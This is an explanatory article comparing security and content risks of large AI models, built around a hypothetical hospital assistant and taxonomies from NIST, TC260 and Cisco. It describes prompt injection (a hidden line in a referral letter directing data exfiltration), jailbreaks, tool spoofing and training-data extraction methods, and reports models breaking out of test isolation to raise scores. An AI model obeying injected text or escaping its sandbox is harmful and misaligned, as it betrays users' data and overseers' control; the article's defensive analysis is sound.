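# Network and Data Security Risks of Large AI Models, and How They Differ from Content Risks

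## What are the two kinds of risk?

Large AI models generate text, images, sound or computer code in response to a request. The best known are large language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Running or using a large AI model carries two kinds of risk. Network and data security risk ("security risk" for short) is the risk that someone breaks into, copies or alters a model, its data or the systems that run it, or that any of these becomes exposed or unavailable. Content risk is the risk that what a model generates is false, unlawful or harmful to people who read or rely on it.

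Suppose a hospital offers its patients an assistant, built on a large language model, that answers questions about appointments, test results and medicines. In its first year, an intruder copies the chat logs, the assistant shows one patient another patient's record, and it tells a third patient to take a drug dose that no doctor prescribed and no reference book lists. The hospital would have to call different people about each of these problems, even though all three could be reported as AI safety failures.

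### The parts of a deployed model

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) uses the term "large language model system" for everything that is deployed. The model is only one component of that system, which also includes the monitoring software and the human operators.

A developer first trains the model to predict the next fragment of a passage, using training data that consists of text, much of it scraped from the public web. The developer then refines the model's behaviour using smaller sets of example answers and human ratings. Training produces the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. The weights hold general patterns of language, but also some particular training text, stored closely enough for the model to reproduce it. Storing text this way is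 called memorisation, and getting it back out by querying the model is called extraction.

Serving software loads the weights onto servers, takes in requests and sends back answers. The hospital very likely rents access from a developer rather than running any of this itself. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that different organisations often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build the application. A failure may therefore be the fault of a company the patient has never heard of.

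For each answer, the model receives a prompt that contains the patient's question and, before it, instructions the patient can't see. The hospital's designers wrote these instructions, which engineers call the system prompt, to tell the model to keep to hospital matters, be brief and not diagnose. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang advise designers to assume that outsiders can recover the system prompt, and to keep passwords and private data out of it.

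The model's weights contain nothing about this morning's blood test, so the system has to look it up. Retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), means fetching documents when a question is asked and giving them to the model to answer from. In the hospital, search software adds the patient's record and a page of the drug list to the prompt. Staff can change the documents every day without retraining the model.

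Many systems also give the model tools, such as a browser, email or a command line. A model that can act through tools is called an agent. The hospital's assistant, for example, might book appointments and send messages to a ward. This access makes any mistake more serious. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang write that text that is harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous in an agent with permission to write to a database.

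The output comes next. It usually goes to the patient's screen, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that software may also build it into a command and run it with no person watching. The logs come last. The hospital and its supplier keep the questions and answers for fault-finding and audit. Because patients tell the assistant about their symptoms, the logs amount to a second set of medical notes.

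### What security protects, and what it leaves out

The settled vocabulary of information security is much older than language models. NIST defines the field as protecting information, and the systems that hold it, from anyone who would see, use, reveal, disrupt, change or destroy them without permission. The aim is to preserve confidentiality, integrity and availability. OpenSSF's glossary entry *CIA Triad* defines confidentiality as preserving authorised restrictions on who may see information, integrity as guarding it against improper modification or destruction, and availability as timely and reliable access to it. Integrity also means that a system's behaviour stays unaltered.

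All three properties apply to the hospital's assistant. Confidentiality covers the logs, patient records, system prompt and training data. Integrity covers the drug list, the model's weights and whatever the assistant writes into the appointment book. Availability fails when a flood of very long requests overloads the servers, or when somebody runs up the hospital's bill until the service stops, which security people call a denial-of-wallet attack.

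Nothing on the list requires a system's answers to be true. A system can keep its data secret and unaltered, respond within a second, and still tell a patient to take ten times too much of a drug. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang extend integrity to cover the correctness of a model's outputs, which would make a wrong answer an integrity failure. But the older definition concerns improper modification, and nobody has modified anything when a model makes up a dose. Vassilev and colleagues use the narrower sense, in which an integrity violation requires an attacker who forces the system to misperform, so plain inaccuracy falls outside their subject.

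Content risk covers problems that security terms do not. The most familiar is fabricated output, also called hallucination or confabulation, in which a model produces a plausible but false statement. Content risk also includes unlawful material and accurate advice that harms the person who follows it.

Some failures start with deliberate manipulation of the model, and the names for these cut across both kinds of risk:

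- **Poisoning** means planting material in training data, or in a store the model reads, to change how the model behaves. A false page slipped into the hospital's drug list would do it.
- **Prompt injection** is text that a model reads as data but obeys as an instruction, against the wishes of the application's owner. A referral letter could carry a line in white type telling the assistant to send the patient's file to an outside address.
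- **A jailbreak** is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, for example a patient's elaborate role-play that ends in instructions for forging a prescription.

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives data and instructions in the same run of text. Vassilev and colleagues compare this flaw to SQL injection, the decades-old trick of typing database commands into a web form. Injections and jailbreaks overlap, and people often confuse them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang reserve "jailbreak" for getting a model to violate its safety policy, whereas an injection may have a different goal, such as stealing data or misusing a tool. Testers measure both kinds of attack by their attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal.

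### The hospital's three failures

| Failure | Who suffers | What it violates | Did anyone attack? | Who gets the call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder copies the chat logs | Every patient in the logs | Confidentiality of stored data | Yes | The security team and the company that hosts the storage |
| The assistant shows one patient another's record | The patient whose record appeared | Confidentiality, by way of the output | No | The engineers who set the access rules, and the privacy officer |
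| The assistant invents a drug dose | The patient who takes it | None of the three security properties; the answer is false | No | The people who build and test the model's answers, with a pharmacist |

The copied logs are the clearest case of security risk. The model may have answered every question perfectly, and the repair (closing the hole, changing the keys, warning the patients) does not require changing the model. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports a real case, in which Cybernews, a security news site, found that the service 302.ai had left a storage area open to outsiders. It held 17.6 million files, and over 144,000 of them were records of AI conversations that included users' personal details. Nobody confirmed malicious access, but the exposure was still a security failure because anyone who found the files could have read them.

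The wrong record is harder to classify. It is a data security problem, though it resembles a content problem because it reaches the victim's neighbour as text on a screen. The text may be entirely accurate, and no secret would have leaked if the model had made the record up. The most likely cause is the retrieval step, where the search software fetched a document that this user had no right to see. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang stress that such a leak can happen even if the underlying model is safe, and that a defence against memorisation will not prevent it. The remedy is to check the user's access rights before the document enters the prompt.

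A breach of confidentiality doesn't need an intruder either. In October 2026, Johns Hopkins alerted 3,182 patients after a worker uploaded patient data to an AI tool that the health system had not approved (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*). The data went into a model rather than coming out of one, as it did in the imagined hospital, but in both cases private information was exposed without an attacker.

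Changing passwords would not fix the invented dose. The hospital needs somebody who can measure how often the assistant gets doses wrong, make it answer from the drug list, and have a pharmacist check answers that could cause serious harm before they reach the patient. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* covers a July 2026 lawsuit that accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence and of failing to safeguard people who ask about their health. The allegations concern what the model told a user, not a server breach. If somebody had planted the wrong dose in the hospital's drug list, the patient would suffer the same injury, but the cause would be a data poisoning attack, and the case would involve both kinds of risk.

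### "Safety", "security" and *anquan*

English speakers use two words for these risks, "safety" and "security", and use them loosely. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) criticizes technical and policy writers for often using the terms interchangeably. Chinese has one word for both, *anquan* (安全), so translators have to choose between them.

Translators differ on whether to render *anquan* as "safety" or "security". The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) is China's main national standard for chatbots and similar services. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, used "safety" in its English title, explaining that the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems, less with deliberate sabotage. The Chinese drafters'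 own English title uses "security". CSET's translator judged "security" the better fit for an earlier Chinese document, the *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper* (2019). Jeff Ding, a political scientist who translates Chinese writing on AI, uses both words, separated by a slash, in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. The Chinese report cites research on jailbreaks, a list of software vulnerabilities and a test in which all fifteen models had hallucination rates above 10 percent, all as matters of *anquan*.

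The 2025 standard mixes the two kinds of risk in the same way. One clause requires providers to audit their code regularly for security vulnerabilities and to inspect the model for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on behaviour an attacker has chosen. The next clause requires at least 90 percent of sampled output to be free of 31 listed types of risk, and also calls for fewer factual errors. A cybersecurity committee administers the whole document.

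The list of 31 risks begins with violations of "core socialist values", among them "undermining national unity and social stability", according to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025). Providers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it monthly. The project's researchers asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The Zhipu and DeepSeek models gave a stock statement about the government's efforts and named no programme. Under the standard, this would count as a model working properly. This view of safety has roots in the Communist Party's idea of state security, which covers political and cultural security and social stability as well as military security, according to Hellström's *Security*.

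In Chinese policy, "content security" (*neirong anquan*) means control of a service's output. It does not mean encryption or the protection of files, as an English reader might assume, and it covers more than censorship. CSET notes that an earlier version of the standard listed algorithmic bias, copyright infringement and the disclosure of personal information together with rules on how to answer questions about China's history and political system. The standard could therefore cover both the hospital's misdirected record and a forbidden remark about Taiwan.

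### Why engineers keep the two apart

The two kinds of risk are separated mostly for practical reasons, since they need different tests, skills and remedies. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a message that Alice sends to Bob. If noise on the line may garble the message *m*, Alice attaches a checksum, *S* = CRC(*m*), a short number computed from the text. Bob computes the same number from the message he received and compares the two. This catches accidental changes but does not stop Eve, who can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a message authentication code, *S* = MAC(*m*, *k*), which depends on a secret key *k* that only she and Bob hold. Bob wants to detect a changed message in both cases, but he needs a different tool when an opponent can adapt.

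Lin and colleagues use the example to separate the two kinds of risk by intent, with accidents on one side and attacks on the other. The hospital's wrong record fits that distinction badly, because nobody attacked the system, yet the fix is access control, an ordinary security measure. Their point about tools still holds. To test the assistant's doses, the hospital would ask it many dosing questions, have pharmacists mark the answers and calculate an error rate. To test the log storage, it would hire someone to break in, and the storage would fail if they found a single way in. A pass mark of 90 percent can make sense for generated text, but log storage that stopped only 90 percent of break-in attempts would be unacceptable.

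Companies that pay outsiders to find flaws have separate procedures for the two kinds of risk. Google asks people to report content problems through the feedback button in the product. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) explains that the button records the user's context and the model version, which Google's safety teams need in order to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model as a whole. An engineer can usually patch a security hole at a specific place in the code, but there is no such place to fix a model's tendency to invent drug doses.

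However, the companies draw the line between the two kinds of risk in different places. Google's reward scheme excludes both prompt injections and jailbreaks (SecurityWeek, *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*). OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of prompt injections that hijack a user's agent, cause a harmful action or a leak, and work at least half the time. But it accepts them under a "safety" programme that it runs alongside its "security" programme. Staff from both programmes sort the submissions and may transfer reports between them.

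## Where do the main taxonomies draw the line?

The AI Risk Repository, a catalogue from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), holds over 1,700 risks, according to *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification for auditors. Taxonomies mainly use four criteria to separate security risks from content risks. Some sort by intent, meaning whether anyone set out to do harm. Others sort by the property that a failure violates, by where the fault arises, or by whether an entry describes an attack or a piece of output. The hospital's misdirected record is a security risk under some of these criteria and a content risk under others.

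### Intent

Lin and colleagues base their definitions of AI safety and AI security on the contrast in their checksum example between noise on the line and an opponent who rewrites the message. They define AI safety as a system's property of avoiding "unintended harmful outcomes to individuals, environments, or institutions", even when its inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use are uncertain. AI security is the property of remaining "resilient against intentional attacks on its data, algorithms, or operations", preserving confidentiality, integrity and availability. A security problem in this sense involves a valuable asset, an adversary who wants to exploit it, and a vulnerability that lets the adversary in.

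The definitions are easy to apply to chatbots. If a model gives wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training data, and a user relies on it, that is a safety failure. If somebody uses prompt injection to get a model past its filters and make it write malicious code, that is a security failure, even though both cases produce harmful text. Hallucination and toxic output count as safety problems, and jailbreaks and stolen data as security problems. This meaning of "safety" is much narrower than the one in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which counts malicious use as a safety matter.

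Intent works well for choosing a test but poorly for classifying leaks. The hospital's misdirected record involves an asset and a vulnerability but no adversary, so it falls under "unintended harmful outcomes", alongside the invented drug dose. Lin and colleagues do list patient privacy under security in their table of applications, but in a column about malicious threats, so the accidental leak has no obvious category.

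Intent can also be impossible to establish. Nobody confirmed whether anyone hostile opened the files that 302.ai left exposed. Under a strict intent criterion, the incident might never be classified, even though the engineers have to close the storage area either way.

### The property violated

In NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues group attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal, under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. A fifth heading covers supply chain attacks, which are defined by how the attacker gets in rather than by a goal. Each attack keeps the same number wherever it appears, and prompt injection, number 018, appears under all four goals.

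The hospital's assistant shows why, since the same technique could cause four kinds of damage. A hidden line in a referral letter could make the assistant stop answering (availability), change what it tells patients about a drug (integrity), send a patient's file to an outsider (privacy) or write something the hospital has forbidden (misuse).

Privacy has the longest list, with nine entries, including data extraction; prompt extraction, which recovers the model's hidden instructions; and membership inference, which determines whether a particular person's record was in the training data. An attacker can attempt all three by querying the model, without entering a server. Treating all model output as a content matter would therefore miss these risks.

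The misuse heading appears only for generative AI. Vassilev and colleagues have a second index for predictive AI, such as systems that classify images, which covers availability, integrity, privacy and the supply chain. A chatbot can explain how to forge a prescription, but a program that labels X-rays can't, so its owner has no such output to forbid. A person can jailbreak a chatbot without reading a secret, altering a file or interrupting the service, so the three older properties of confidentiality, integrity and availability don't quite cover misuse.

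The NIST taxonomy covers less than its headings suggest. It leaves out plain inaccuracy, and it also leaves out the misdirected record, because nobody attacked the hospital. In effect, NIST requires both an attack and a resulting violation of something on its list. Without the first condition, the loss of confidentiality would be enough to put the record under security, where the engineers who set access rights would find it.

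The taxonomy also covers only attacks that exploit the "statistical, data-based nature" of machine learning. It therefore excludes copying the hospital's logs with a stolen password, which falls under ordinary cybersecurity guidance.

NIST's separate document for risk managers, the *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (NIST AI 600-1, 2024), does not group risks into security and content categories. It lists twelve risks in alphabetical order, with confabulation, data privacy and information security as separate entries. A hospital manager using the list would treat an invented dose, a misdirected record and an intruder as three separate problems. That may be enough classification for a checklist.

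### The place where the fault arises

China's National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), the standards committee responsible for the chatbot standard with 31 types of risk, classifies risks by origin. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) has two top-level categories. Inherent risks come from the technology itself: models and algorithms, data, and the systems they run on. Application risks come from its use, and the framework divides them into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks.

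TC260's two categories, inherent risks and application risks, each mix security and content risks. Under inherent risks, TC260 puts "unreliable output", meaning hallucination, in the same group as theft of a model's parameters. Data leakage and poisoned training data are in the next group. Application risks include "information and content safety", which covers the spread of false information, discrimination, privacy leakage and threats to "ideological security". TC260 therefore treats a made-up fact as an inherent risk when the model produces it and as an application risk when it spreads. Another application entry covers hallucinations that endanger people or property, for instance in self-driving cars and medical diagnosis.

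Leaks are just as scattered, and the same patient's record could appear in any of three places depending on how it got out. A leak through unauthorised access or careless data processing is an inherent risk. A leak through staff who paste internal data into an AI service is an application risk, as the Johns Hopkins upload would be. Privacy leakage through generated text comes under information content.

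Sorting risks by origin is useful because it helps show who can act on them. A developer can remove personal data before training, but only an employer can stop its staff from pasting patient files into a chatbot. TC260 accordingly matches groups of risks with groups of countermeasures, though the match is loose for fabricated output. For inherent model risks, TC260 recommends better explainability and secure development standards. It lists the measure that deals most directly with "unexpected, untruthful, and inaccurate outputs" under cognitive risks instead, alongside research on countering "cognitive warfare".

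TC260 released version 2.0 in September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European office that follows Chinese standards, describes the main changes:

- A third top category, derivative risks, covers the wider effects of mass adoption, such as lost jobs, demand for energy and damage to education.
- Risks now have five grades, from low to extremely serious, which depend on where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it operates.
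- The safety guidelines follow the life cycle of a system, where version 1.0 had addressed developers, providers and users in turn.

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* attributes all three categories to version 1.0, but that 2024 text has only two. It does include some of the missing category's content, listing changing views of employment and the prospect of AI escaping human control as "ethical risks" of application.

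The new category left the older problem of leaks and falsehoods unchanged. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin Yuchen, 2025), a journalist's summary of version 2.0, lists poisoning and privacy leakage among data risks and disinformation among broader societal risks. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, said the additions go beyond familiar topics such as "harmful content". Much of the third category, including pressure on electricity and water supplies, is neither a security risk nor a content risk.

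The framework is not binding, and its headings are not listed in order of priority. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count nearly thirty risks in version 2.0. They expect China to keep emphasizing control of politically sensitive content, which has been the main reason for its binding AI rules so far.

Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 kept the framework's basic approach of classifying risks, addressing them with technical measures and adding wider governance. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) also keeps the three top categories, but moves several entries in ways that affect the line between security and content.

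Poisoning is one of them. In 2024 it shared an entry with "improper content" in training data, so a falsehood planted by an attacker counted as the same risk as one collected by a careless developer. They now have separate entries. The poisoning entry also extends beyond training to the document stores, web pages and agent memories that a model reads in use, which would cover a false page in the hospital's drug list. TC260 therefore now separates accident from attack within the data group, much as Lin and colleagues do.

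Version 1.0 listed both weight theft and fabricated output under models and algorithms. Version 3.0 moves weight theft to computing facilities and the operating environment, alongside hijacked training jobs and interrupted computation. Hallucination remains a model risk, as do injection attacks that bypass a model's guardrails to make it produce unlawful text, so the category includes both deliberate attacks and unintended errors.

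TC260 also lists false statements about people as a data security risk. The entry covers models that output inaccurate or incomplete personal information because the system has not ensured the quality of the personal information it handles. The classification depends on whom the falsehood harms and has little to do with how it arose. If the hospital's assistant invents a drug dose, the failure belongs to the model group, but an invented criminal conviction for a patient belongs to the data group, even though the model may have produced both in exactly the same way.

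One of version 3.0's examples is hard to classify by intent. TC260 cites reports of models that exploited flaws in the test environment, broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems to improve their test scores. This is an intrusion by any ordinary standard, but no person set out to attack those systems, and Lin and colleagues' definitions don't make clear whether the model counts as an adversary or a defective product.

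Chinese work on the subject commonly sorts risks by origin. *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also divides large-model risks into endogenous and application security, on the ground that risks arise either from a model's internal complexity or from its interactions with the outside. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), whose writing group came largely from Chinese institutions, instead sorts risks by impact into five areas: misuse and crime, information integrity, critical systems, social cognition and structure, and catastrophic risks. Harms caused by the same model fault, such as a falsehood and a power station failure, can therefore fall into different areas.

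### Attacks on one list, outputs on another

Cisco, the American networking company, uses two lists rather than a single dividing rule. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade et al., 2025) models the first on the catalogues that security teams already use for ordinary hacking. This list contains 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques for achieving them and 112 subtechniques. The second contains 25 categories of harmful content, which apply whether or not there was an attack.

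One subtechnique, "trusted agent spoofing", is an example of a technical risk because it can expose data without anyone reading harmful text. An attacker registers a malicious tool under the same name as a company's real database tool and gives it a higher priority. Agents that need the database then connect to the attacker's tool and send it their data.

The content list has 25 categories in five groups. Sixteen, from profanity to chemical and nuclear weapons, come under "safety harms and toxicity". Four come under "integrity compromise": hallucinations and misinformation, and unauthorised financial, legal and medical advice. The other groups are cybersecurity and hacking (two categories), intellectual property (two) and privacy (one).

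The terms "integrity" and "supply chain" make this scheme harder to compare with the others because their meanings vary. On Cisco's technical side, "integrity" has its usual security meaning. On the content side, it concerns falsehood, trust and professional boundaries, so the invented dose is an "integrity" problem even though nobody has altered the model. Chang and colleagues use "supply chain" for tampered model files, poisoned data and malicious software packages, which they divide into 22 types. TC260 uses it for foreign governments cutting off China's access to chips, software and tools.

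The separation is least convincing for private data. The privacy category covers personal, health and payment-card information in a model's output, and the intellectual property group includes passwords and internal manuals. Leaking any of these is a confidentiality failure. If an attacker extracts the data, the theft also belongs in the first list, and recording it in both is useful. A leak without an attack appears only as a content risk, because the first list is based on attackers' goals and has no natural place for it.

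That could lead the hospital to the wrong fix. A content filter can detect a blood test result in an answer, but it cannot determine from the text whether this patient has a right to see it. Blocking every result would stop patients from seeing their own. The right fix is still the access check, which is a security control.

Chang and colleagues treat the lists as related. They describe an attacker who uses one prompt injection both to bypass content filters and to steal proprietary training data. They also recommend testing whether various jailbreaks can make a model produce each type of content on the second list, so that testers examine the method and the result together.

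Their comparison with rival schemes is less persuasive. They score five frameworks, or groups of frameworks, on seven dimensions and give their own a "yes" on all seven. They give the lists from OWASP, a software security foundation, a "no" for content safety, although OWASP's 2025 list for language model applications has an entry for misinformation.

### Five cases against four criteria

A criterion misplaces a case when it groups the case with failures that need different people and different repairs. The table applies each criterion to five cases. It uses the current Chinese framework for the place-of-origin criterion, except in the second row, where the 2024 version is more explicit.

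| Case | Intent (Lin and colleagues) | Property violated (Vassilev and colleagues) | Place of origin (TC260) | Attack or output (Chang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder copies chat logs from a server | Security | Confidentiality, though an ordinary break-in is outside NIST's scope | Inherent: data or computing facilities | Attack |
| An assistant shows a user somebody else's record, with no attacker | Safety: misplaced | Confidentiality, but outside NIST's scope | Inherent: data leakage | Output: misplaced |
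| A legal assistant cites a court case that never existed | Safety | None | Inherent: model. Misplaced at the top level | Output |
| A user jailbreaks a chatbot into writing malware | Security, which leaves out the harmful text | Misuse | Inherent: model | Both |
| Somebody plants false text in training data, and the model gives false medical advice | Security, which leaves out the false advice | Integrity | Inherent: data | Both |

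Everyone can agree that the server intrusion is a security matter, even though NIST's taxonomy of machine-learning attacks doesn't cover it.

Accidental disclosure is the risk most often misclassified. Classifying risks by intent groups it with hallucinations because nobody meant any harm, and Cisco's lists group it with hate speech and bad legal advice because it appears as text. Only classifying by the security property violated leads directly to the right fix, and only if we drop NIST's requirement of an attack.

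Sorting risks by place of origin has a different weakness. All five cases can be classed as inherent risks, so the top level does not separate a break-in from a false citation. The subgroups do better, but a reader who knows only that a risk is "inherent" can't tell whether it needs a security engineer or someone who can check case law. TC260 made the division for a different purpose, which was to distinguish faults in the technology from faults in its use.

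The invented court case shows the limit of the property criterion. The model, the data and the server may all be in order, so no property fails and the criterion correctly keeps the case out of security. But a law firm can't decide what to do next from that alone. The firm also needs to ask whether the output is false, unlawful or harmful to someone who relies on it.

Jailbreaks and poisoning show why the second question must be separate from the first. Intent makes each of them a security case, but somebody still has to deal with the malware or correct the advice, and false advice harms a patient who follows it whether or not an attacker planted it. Classifying by intent also makes the fifth case depend on how the falsehood entered the training data. If it had come from a careless website, Lin and colleagues' definitions would make it a safety failure, although the model's answer might be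 identical. The source does matter to the investigator, who has to look for other planted text if there was an attack and for better sources if there was not.

Of the four, the property criterion that doesn't require an attack is the most reliable test of whether a failure is a security risk. It works best alongside a separate question about the output, where the answer to both can be yes. Cisco's two lists come close to this arrangement, but the technical list has no entry for accidental leaks.

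MIT's AI Risk Repository also uses two labels. As *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes it, one gives the cause (the entity responsible, whether the act was intentional, and when it happened) and the other gives the domain, such as misinformation, privacy or system security. The misdirected record becomes an unintentional privacy failure, a classification that covers both its cause and its effect. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* contrasts domains of harm with TC260's sorting by source, and gives agents their own category because the major regulations predate agents. However, an agent can leak a file, spread a falsehood and damage a database in one session, so a category for agents identifies the kind of system that failed but not the kind of failure.

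### The argument for managing both together

In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024), Xiangyu Qi, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues object to treating AI safety and AI security separately. They observe that the two fields developed somewhat independently, with different objectives and inconsistent definitions. Some researchers count resistance to attack as part of safety, while others exclude it.

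Their best argument is that safety measures often depend on security, a point Lin and colleagues adopt. Suppose the hospital adds a filter that blocks any drug dose above the recommended maximum. Pharmacists test it on a thousand ordinary questions, and it catches every dangerous answer. Then a line hidden in a referral letter causes the model to write an excessive dose in words instead of figures, and the filter lets it through. The pharmacists' result was correct for ordinary questions, but it didn't show whether the filter would stop someone trying to get past it. If the security team had treated drug doses as a content problem, and the pharmacists had treated hidden instructions as a security problem, nobody would have tested the two together.

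Security can also depend on safety. Lin and colleagues note that an overly trusting disposition, which they class as a safety flaw, makes a model easier to manipulate into giving up data. The security team may need help from the people who train the model to fix this.

This is a strong argument for joint planning and testing but a weaker one for a single category, which Qi and colleagues don't ask for. They point out that people in aviation and nuclear power often distinguish protection against accidents from protection against malicious acts, and they want AI risk managers to address both sets of objectives explicitly. Lin and colleagues insist on strict definitions but give much the same practical advice: one risk management framework, teams with mixed skills, and tests for both kinds of failure.

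A hospital gains most from managing security and content risks together when an attack works through the model's behaviour, as in jailbreaks, prompt injections and poisoning. The benefit is smallest for failures that have little in common, such as copied chat logs and an invented drug dose.

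## How does data leak out of a large model, and what limits it?

The misdirected record leaked through the hospital's search software. Private data can also leak from the model's weights, the system prompt or stored conversations. An eavesdropper may also be able to tell from encrypted traffic what a patient is asking about. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang argue that a privacy test has to specify where the data is, because each place needs a different defence.

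### Why models memorise some text

Training adjusts a model's weights to make the actual next token, a word or piece of a word, more probable. General patterns are usually enough. A model trained on many letters can predict "sincerely" after "Yours" without storing any particular letter. But no pattern predicts the last four digits of a phone number, so the model can only improve its prediction by storing them. Repetition makes storage more likely because every copy of a passage pushes the weights in the same direction. This is why rare and duplicated sequences are among the easiest to extract.

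*Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorisation, where a model's weights encode training text, from extraction, where someone gets the model to output that text. A model may have memorised a passage that no practical number of queries will extract. Researchers can't simply look up a passage in the weights, so they usually measure memorisation by trying to extract text. In the standard test, they take 100 tokens of known training text, give the model the first 50 and check whether it produces the other 50.

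The usual version of this test makes the model choose the most probable token at every step, so each prompt has only one possible answer. Chatbots normally choose with some randomness, however, and a user can ask again. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore ask how many tries an extraction would take. If the model produces a passage with probability *p* on each try, it fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent tries all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the passage at least once is therefore:

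1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 0.001, a hundred tries give a 9.5 percent chance of seeing the passage at least once. An even chance takes at least log(0.5) ÷ log(0.999) tries, which rounds up to 693, and a 90 percent chance takes 2,302. A person typing questions would probably give up before that, but a script can keep running. One success may be enough for the attacker, because some secrets, such as card numbers, can be checked elsewhere.

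Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 passages from the emails of Enron, the collapsed American energy company. The emails were in the training data of Pythia, a family of open research models. With the single-answer method, they extracted 1.3 percent of the passages from a model with 2.8 billion parameters (weights) and 3.07 percent from one with 12 billion. With unlimited tries, the figures rose to 9.04 and 16.07 percent. They also found that phone numbers were easier to extract the more often they appeared in the training data.

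A model might produce a passage by luck if it had enough tries, so the researchers also tested the smaller model on spam emails it had not seen in training. For the Enron emails, 4.4 percent of passages had at least a 90 percent chance of appearing within 500,000 tries, compared with 0.3 percent for the unseen emails, so luck explains little of the result.

### How much text researchers have extracted

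A chatbot told to repeat a sentence will usually do so whether or not the sentence was in its training data, so the repetition is weak evidence that the model memorized it. Short matches are also weak evidence, because any fluent writer will produce some common phrases. Cooper puts the accepted minimum for a claim of extraction at 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, replace this rule of thumb with a comparison. They measure how readily a model produces passages from its training data, and set the threshold by measuring the same for similar passages that it can't have memorised. With 5,000 of these control passages and a tolerated false-positive rate of 1 percent, a passage counts as memorised only if the model gives it a higher probability than the 50th most probable control.

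A test on OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, used Wikipedia passages from before and after its training cutoff. When the model had to produce only ten tokens, it matched 7.54 percent of the training passages, but it also matched 1.84 percent of the later ones, which are false positives. About a quarter of the apparent extraction was therefore no evidence of memorisation. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74 and 0.04 percent. The comparison is imperfect because newer articles describe newer events, which alone may make them harder to predict.

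The same researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download, on four books in its training data. For each book, they set the threshold using a later book by the same author. By this measure, the model had memorised 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 percent of *The Hunger Games*, 31.3 percent of *We Were Eight Years in Power* and almost none of *Killer Instinct*.

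In practice, an attacker could extract much less of this text. With up to 100,000 tries per passage, they could expect to extract 12.3 percent of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. Some of the other memorised passages have about a 10⁻²¹ chance of appearing on each try. By the formula above, an attacker would need about 3 × 10²¹ tries for a 95 percent chance of seeing such a passage. At a thousand tries a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore want to reserve the term "extractable memorization" for memorised passages that can be obtained within a realistic number of queries.

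Those estimates are for separate short passages. An attacker can extract more by repeatedly feeding the model's output back to it and asking it to continue. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) describes rebuilding a highly memorised book from a single opening prompt. The researchers had not expected this to be possible until they found that Llama 3 models had memorised some books about ten times more heavily than their worst-case estimates.

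Commercial chatbots are harder to test because their developers train them to refuse such requests and filter the output. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract thirteen books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They supplied only the opening words of a book, then repeatedly asked for the next part. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, to exclude coincidental matches. As a control, they also tried a novel published after all four models' training cutoffs, and none could continue it.

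These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Share of the book extracted | Longest passage | Cost of the repeated requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

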